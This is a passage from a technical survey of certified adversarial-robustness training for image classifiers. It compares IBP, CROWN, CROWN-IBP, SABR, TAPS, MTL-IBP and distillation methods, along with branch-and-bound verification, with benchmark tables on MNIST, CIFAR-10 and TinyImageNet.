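IBP beats CROWN in every row when both are trained with ordinary gradients, but CROWN beats IBP in every row when both are trained with PGPE. CROWN with PGPE also beats IBP with ordinary gradients at the small radii, while IBP with ordinary gradients is the best at the large radii.

This reversal is the strongest evidence that the shape of the loss matters, but the training conditions probably hurt IBP more than CROWN. All the PGPE runs started from a network trained against PGD, on which interval bounds are extremely loose. At the small radii, the group also did not increase the radius gradually, and IBP depends heavily on a gradual increase.

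### Larger networks and the remaining gap

PGPE was too slow for larger networks, so Balauca and colleagues used RGS for a five-layer network with 166,000 weights on MNIST and 281,000 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the certified error when training started from the weights of the finished IBP network.

| Data set and radius | IBP | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, RGS | CROWN, RGS after IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
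| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.18% | 4.05% | 2.85% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 54.64% | 46.84% | 45.09% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 12.29% | – | 12.96% | 11.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.88% | – | 74.75% | 70.75% |

On this network, the tighter bound trains the better model on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CROWN leads IBP by almost 8 points with ordinary gradients, and RGS adds less than 2 more, so most of the advantage comes from the bound. On a wider network of 1.25 million weights, CROWN with RGS reached 40.66%, compared with 44.01% for IBP on a network almost 14 times as large.

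RGS is also a less direct test than PGPE, because averaging gradients does not capture jumps. At $w = 0$ in the one-unit example, the ordinary gradient is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so RGS gives an average of 0.5, but the slope of the smoothed loss is −3.5. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous. Its gains may come from reducing curvature or from the added noise, so they do not show that jumps caused the original problem.

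Training with CROWN takes far more computation than training with IBP. Training the five-layer network with IBP took 10 minutes on one L4 graphics card for MNIST and an hour for CIFAR-10. With CROWN and RGS, it took about 70 GPU-hours for MNIST and 350 for CIFAR-10. RGS only doubles the computation, so most of the difference comes from CROWN itself. With CROWN and PGPE, training even the three-layer network on MNIST took about 540 GPU-hours.

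At the large radii, smoothing did not close the gap to IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes many more units unstable, so a network needs strong regularisation to remain verifiable, and that CROWN provides too little. Their error rates do not fit this explanation well. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained with CROWN and RGS had a PGD error of 74.07% and a certified error of 74.75%, so almost every image was either misclassified under attack or certified as robust. The network was easy to verify but less robust than the IBP network, whose certified error was 70.88%.

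The runs that started from IBP weights suggest that the result depends on the path training takes. From those weights, CROWN with RGS slightly improved on the IBP network at both large radii, although the extra training may account for part of the gain. Good weights for the tighter bound therefore exist close to IBP's solution, but CROWN training did not reach them from an ordinary start, even with smoothing.

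## Can cheap and tight bounds be combined?

Combining fast bounds with tight ones has produced networks with lower certified errors than any in the 2018 comparisons. The most successful approach trains the network with a loss that mixes an attack with a little IBP, then certifies it with a slow, exact verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this has reduced the certified error from about 46% to about 35%. At 8/255 the gains are much smaller, and well-tuned IBP is still about as good as the newer ways of training ReLU networks.

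### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP to avoid most of CROWN's computation. It bounds the hidden units with interval propagation, then makes only one backward pass per rival class to bound the margin.

The training loss mixes this bound with the plain interval bound:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(m) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell\big((1 - \beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\big).$$

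Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy as a function of the margins, $m$ contains the margins at the unperturbed input, and the underlined terms are lower bounds over the ball. A weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the second loss term is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the two-input network at radius 1, IBP gives −0.4 and a backward pass with slope 0.5 gives 0.2. With $\beta = 1/2$, training would use −0.1. CROWN's usual rule would choose a slope of 0 here, and its bound would be no tighter than IBP's.

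The weight $\beta$ normally falls from 1 to 0 while the radius rises. The backward bound is more useful early in training, but once the network has adapted to intervals, it is often looser than the interval bound. For one MNIST network trained with IBP at radius 0.3, Zhang and colleagues found a certified error of 10.68% with intervals and 65.26% with CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where linear bounds train better networks, they kept $\beta$ at 1 throughout.

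The table shows their results for the large network. Each figure is the lowest certified error over three schedules for $\kappa$.

| Data set and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.75% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% |

At a radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP matched the 46.11% verified error of the best single network trained with the dual bound, and its clean error was about 3 points lower. It was also less sensitive than plain IBP to the training schedule. Plain IBP failed to converge reliably on some of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tried when the loss contained no clean term and the radius rose quickly.

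Their paper also qualifies the IBP result at 8/255 in the 2018 comparison. Gowal and colleagues told them that the certified error of 68.44% from interval bounds required an extra loss term from PGD training. Without that term, the error was 73.52% with interval bounds and 72.91% with exact or linear-programming verification. Both figures are still lower than the dual bound's 78.22%, but one of IBP's best-known results already came from training that combined IBP with an attack.

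### Weakening IBP with an attack

Networks trained with PGD are hard to certify, and IBP regularises more than necessary, so several later methods use a loss between the two.

MTL-IBP does this most directly, by minimising

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1 - a)\,L_{\text{attack}} + a\,L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

With $a = 0$ this is adversarial training, and with $a = 1$ it is IBP. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) calls a loss expressive if one parameter can move it continuously between these two extremes.

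SABR, the small-box method mentioned in the previous section, comes from Müller and colleagues' *Certified Training* (2022). PGD first looks for a harmful point in the ball, and the IBP loss then covers only a box of radius $\tau$ around that point. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) writes the loss as

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \max_{x' \in B_{\epsilon - \tau}(x)} L_{\text{IBP}}(x', y, \tau).$$

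Limiting the centre $x'$ to the ball of radius $\epsilon - \tau$ keeps the whole small box inside the original ball. In practice, PGD only approximates the maximum.

In the two-input network at radius 1, the margin is lowest where $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, so an attack could return the centre. With $\tau = 0.2$, the interval bound is $0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.24$ on the small box, compared with $-0.4$ on the whole ball. But the small box covers only 4% of the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, even a box with 40% of the full radius covers less than $10^{-1222}$ of the ball's volume.

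TAPS splits the network in two instead of shrinking the input box as SABR does. It propagates intervals through the first part to get a box of possible activations, then uses PGD to search that box for the activations that cause the highest loss in the second part. The interval step overestimates the range of activations and PGD may underestimate the worst-case loss, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS combines the two methods by starting TAPS from SABR's small box.

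### Why the proof has to come afterwards

None of these hybrid losses is guaranteed to be at least as high as the worst-case loss. Suppose a two-class classifier has a true minimum margin of −1 on some image, so an adversarial example exists. An attack finds a margin no lower than 2, and IBP gives a lower bound of −3. The attack loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.13$, the true worst-case loss is 1.31 and the IBP loss is 3.05. With $a = 0.1$, the MTL-IBP loss is about 0.42, which is below the true worst-case loss.

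With two classes, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when the margin is zero, so a valid upper bound of 0.42 would prove the image robust. The image isn't robust, so 0.42 is not a valid upper bound. SABR can also underestimate the worst-case loss if the harmful inputs lie outside its small box, and TAPS can do so if PGD misses them in the second part of the network.

This doesn't make the final certificates less reliable, because a separate, sound verifier computes them from the finished weights. A poor training loss can still leave the network vulnerable or hard to certify.

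### Branch and bound

The verifiers used with these networks mostly rely on branch and bound. Like the exact solvers described earlier, they split unstable ReLUs into "on" and "off" cases, but they bound each case with a fast incomplete method. They discard every case with a positive bound and split the rest again, stopping if an attack finds a negative margin.

The two-input network needs one such split at radius 3. The sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ then ranges from −6 to 6, so both hidden units are unstable. The upper edge of the second unit's triangle gives $z_2 \le \tfrac23 s + 4$. A lower line with slope $\alpha$ gives $z_1 \ge \alpha s$. Together they give

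$$m \ge \big(\alpha - \tfrac{4}{15}\big)s - 0.4.$$

Even the best slope, 4/15, gives only −0.4, so no choice of slope can certify the network. The verifier therefore splits on the second unit:

- If the unit is off, $z_2 = 0$ and the margin is $z_1 + 1.2$. A slope of $\alpha = 0$ gives a lower bound of 1.2.
- If the unit is on, $z_2 = s + 2$ and the margin is at least $(\alpha - 0.4)s + 0.4$. A slope of $\alpha = 0.4$ gives a lower bound of 0.4.

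Both bounds are positive, so the network is certified after one split.

These are the same slopes that Wong and Kolter fixed at $u/(u - l)$ to keep training fast. A verifier has more time and can optimise them for each case, as alpha-beta-CROWN does by gradient ascent. The "beta" in its name refers to a multiplier $\beta$ for the condition that defines each case, and is unrelated to the mixing weight in CROWN-IBP. If the verifier splits on the first unit at radius 1, the margin in the "on" case is $0.6s + 0.4$. A bound that ignores the condition $s \ge 0$ falls to −0.8 over the whole ball. Because $\beta s$ is never negative in this case, subtracting it from the margin keeps the bound valid, and $\beta = 0.6$ raises the bound to 0.4.

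Backward passes are simpler than the linear programs that mixed-integer solvers use, and a graphics card can process many cases at once.

Branch and bound reduces certified error most at small radii. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published MTL-IBP results on CIFAR-10 with fast incomplete verification and with complete verification. Complete verification lowers the certified error from 48.65% to 36.76% at 2/255, but only from 65.36% to 64.56% at 8/255.

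The choice of verifier can change which training method looks best. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks at 2/255 with published settings and certified them with CROWN alone, IBP had a certified error of 46.79% and MTL-IBP had 49.91%. With complete verification, MTL-IBP has the lower error by a wide margin. Networks trained with hybrid losses keep some looseness that IBP training would have removed, and the complete verifier's search has to resolve it later.

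### The methods under equal conditions

Papers on new training methods often copied older methods' results from publications that used weaker verifiers and less tuning. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) implemented the main methods in one library of the same name. They used each method to train CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, and certified the trained networks with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. They also fixed faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation and tuned the regularisation for each method.

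The table converts their accuracies to errors. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs of 200 kinds of object.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 32.51% | 44.01% | 51.49% | 64.72% | 73.23% | 80.18% |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.40% | 42.89% | 51.75% | 67.41% | 71.56% | 77.86% |
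| SABR | 22.14% | 36.39% | 47.29% | 64.66% | 69.42% | 79.04% |
| TAPS | 25.56% | 38.73% | 50.04% | 64.75% | 71.36% | 78.42% |
| STAPS | 22.95% | 35.79% | 48.51% | 64.89% | 69.37% | 77.69% |
| MTL-IBP | 21.18% | 35.59% | 45.72% | 64.59% | 64.03% | 72.27% |

At 2/255, the best hybrids have certified errors about 8 points lower than IBP and clean errors about 10 points lower. At 8/255, the certified errors of IBP and the four hybrids differ by at most 0.3 points, or 30 test images. The hybrids' remaining advantage is in clean error, which is almost 6 points lower for MTL-IBP than for IBP.

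Better tuning also reduced the apparent progress since IBP. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's advantage in certified error over the improved IBP from Shi and colleagues fell from 10.4 points in the original publications to 8.4 in CTBench. At 8/255, it fell from 0.47 points to 0.13.

CROWN-IBP no longer beats IBP at 8/255. Much of its original advantage there may have come from a steadier start to training, which IBP now also gets from Shi and colleagues' initialisation, normalisation and penalties. The CTBench version of CROWN-IBP also differs from the original in using loss fusion, which bounds the final loss directly instead of each margin. This makes training practical with 200 classes, where the original method would need 199 backward passes.

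### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A table with one network per method can still mislead, because a method's lower certified error may come with a higher clean error. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the methods' Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's front if no other network trained with that method has a lower value for one error without a higher value for the other.

An automated search over the training settings ran 300 trials for each method and benchmark. Fast incomplete verifiers scored each trial, and alpha-beta-CROWN then certified a selection of the best networks. The table shows the settings with the lowest certified error among those listed for comparison with earlier work.

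| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 30.82% | 44.01% | 49.02% | 64.65% | 67.88% | 78.40% |
| CROWN-IBP | 23.67% | 39.06% | 47.53% | 65.59% | 69.18% | 77.80% |
| SABR | 19.85% | 35.56% | 45.07% | 65.04% | 59.39% | 71.14% |
| MTL-IBP | 20.13% | 35.46% | 45.82% | 64.73% | 60.25% | 69.33% |

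Only SABR and MTL-IBP networks were on the combined front at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. SABR was generally better for achieving a low clean error, and MTL-IBP for achieving the lowest certified error.

At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues found IBP and CROWN-IBP strongest among networks with low clean error, and SABR and MTL-IBP strongest when certified error matters more, but the differences were small. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP were again almost tied, and the listed IBP network had a certified error of 6.00%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled since IBP was introduced.

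Tuning CROWN-IBP at 2/255 cut its certified error by almost 4 points compared with CTBench. Kaulen and colleagues ran it without loss fusion on CIFAR-10, which generally worked better. Their search also supported Zhang and colleagues' schedule for $\beta$, since a high final value worked best at 2/255 and a value near zero worked best at 8/255. For plain IBP, the best settings it found gave more weight to the clean loss than recent papers had, often with a longer warm-up.

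Most of the published errors are probably a little too low, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments for comparability. When they instead chose settings on held-out training images, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Holding out a fifth of the training images may explain part of the difference.

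### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the attack loss in MTL-IBP with guidance from a second network. They first train this teacher against attacks, then train a student with the same architecture. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

$$L = (1 - a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + a\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

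$P$ is a network's list of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much two such lists differ. The student therefore learns to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher does on the clean one.

The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the distillation term is smallest at a finite margin. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two classes, the student's best margin between them is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. Their loss provides even less of a guarantee than MTL-IBP's, because the distillation term is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

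At 2/255, the teacher had a clean error of 11.33%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student had a clean error of 20.79% and a certified error of 34.92%, compared with 35.59% for MTL-IBP in CTBench. At 8/255, the student's certified error was 64.16%, 0.43 points below MTL-IBP's. On TinyImageNet, its certified error was 71.81%, lower than CTBench's 72.27% but higher than the 69.33% that Kaulen and colleagues reached by tuning MTL-IBP. Distillation therefore helps less than better tuning on that data set, though AD-CERT might also improve if tuned as thoroughly.

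Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which makes the student match the teacher's internal features. When both methods used the same teacher and the settings chosen for AD-CERT, AD-CERT's certified error at 2/255 was 5.4 points lower. However, CC-DIST's own published certified error is 35.40%, within half a point of AD-CERT's.

The amount of IBP in the loss can be very small. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values of $a$ between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering $a$ reduced the clean error and the error under attack. It also reduced the certified error up to a point, after which the network rapidly became impossible to certify.

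The same comparison includes SortNet, which uses an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead of a ReLU network. Its certified error at 8/255 is 59.61%, about 4.5 points lower than AD-CERT's, so the stall at 8/255 may be specific to IBP-trained ReLU networks. At 2/255 SortNet does much worse, with a certified error of 43.06%.

### Does certified training also help against attacks?

Certified training can improve resistance to attacks, mainly at large radii or when compared with a weak form of adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues studied training with attacks that take a single gradient step, which needs much less computation than training with PGD but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the single-step attack but its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero.

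On CIFAR-10, this happened about halfway through training at 8/255 and within three epochs at 24/255. Adding an IBP-based term prevented it at both radii. With a stronger single-step attack at 24/255, the combined methods also resisted attacks better than five-step PGD training and took less time.

One of these methods, ForwAbs, needs only one extra pass through the network. It propagates interval widths through the absolute values of the weights and ignores the ReLUs, then adds the final width to the attack loss as a penalty. In the two-input network at radius 1, ForwAbs gives a width of 5.6 for the margin, compared with 3.6 from IBP.

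De Palma and colleagues also report that, at large radii on CIFAR-10, IBP alone beat training with ten PGD steps. Shallower networks and longer training favoured the certified methods. However, they tuned the mixtures for resistance to attacks, and settings chosen to maximise certificates can make a network less resistant.

Mao and colleagues report results for networks tuned for certification. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network's error under attack was 32.31%, compared with 27.59% for PGD training. At 8/255, the two errors were almost equal, at 63.98% and 64.07%, while EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, had an error of 57.52%. The adversarially trained networks also had much lower clean errors at that radius, about 21% compared with 46% for MTL-IBP. Certified training thus provides proofs but greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, and its slight advantage over PGD under attack at 8/255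 disappears when it is compared with stronger adversarial training.

### How large are the certified networks?

CNN7, the standard network in these experiments, is still small. Balauca and colleagues' comparison implies that it has about 17 million weights on CIFAR-10, roughly as many as the large network that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2018. Certified errors have fallen since then mainly because of better training and verification, not larger networks.

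Kaulen and colleagues also tried networks with five and nine layers and narrower and wider versions of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide version did very well across the range of trade-offs, but some standard CNN7 and five-layer networks were also on the combined front. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image in this test, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

On TinyImageNet, their best MTL-IBP network is certified on 30.67% of the test images at a radius of one brightness level. TinyImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10, but its images are still much smaller than full-size photographs.

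Verification now takes much more computation than a single training run. According to *Certified Training*, training a SABR network on one RTX 2080 Ti takes about 7 hours for CIFAR-10 and two and a half days for TinyImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify the SABR networks they selected on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image lowered those totals to 227 and 208 hours without changing the fronts. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future work aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer searches to certify a few more images.
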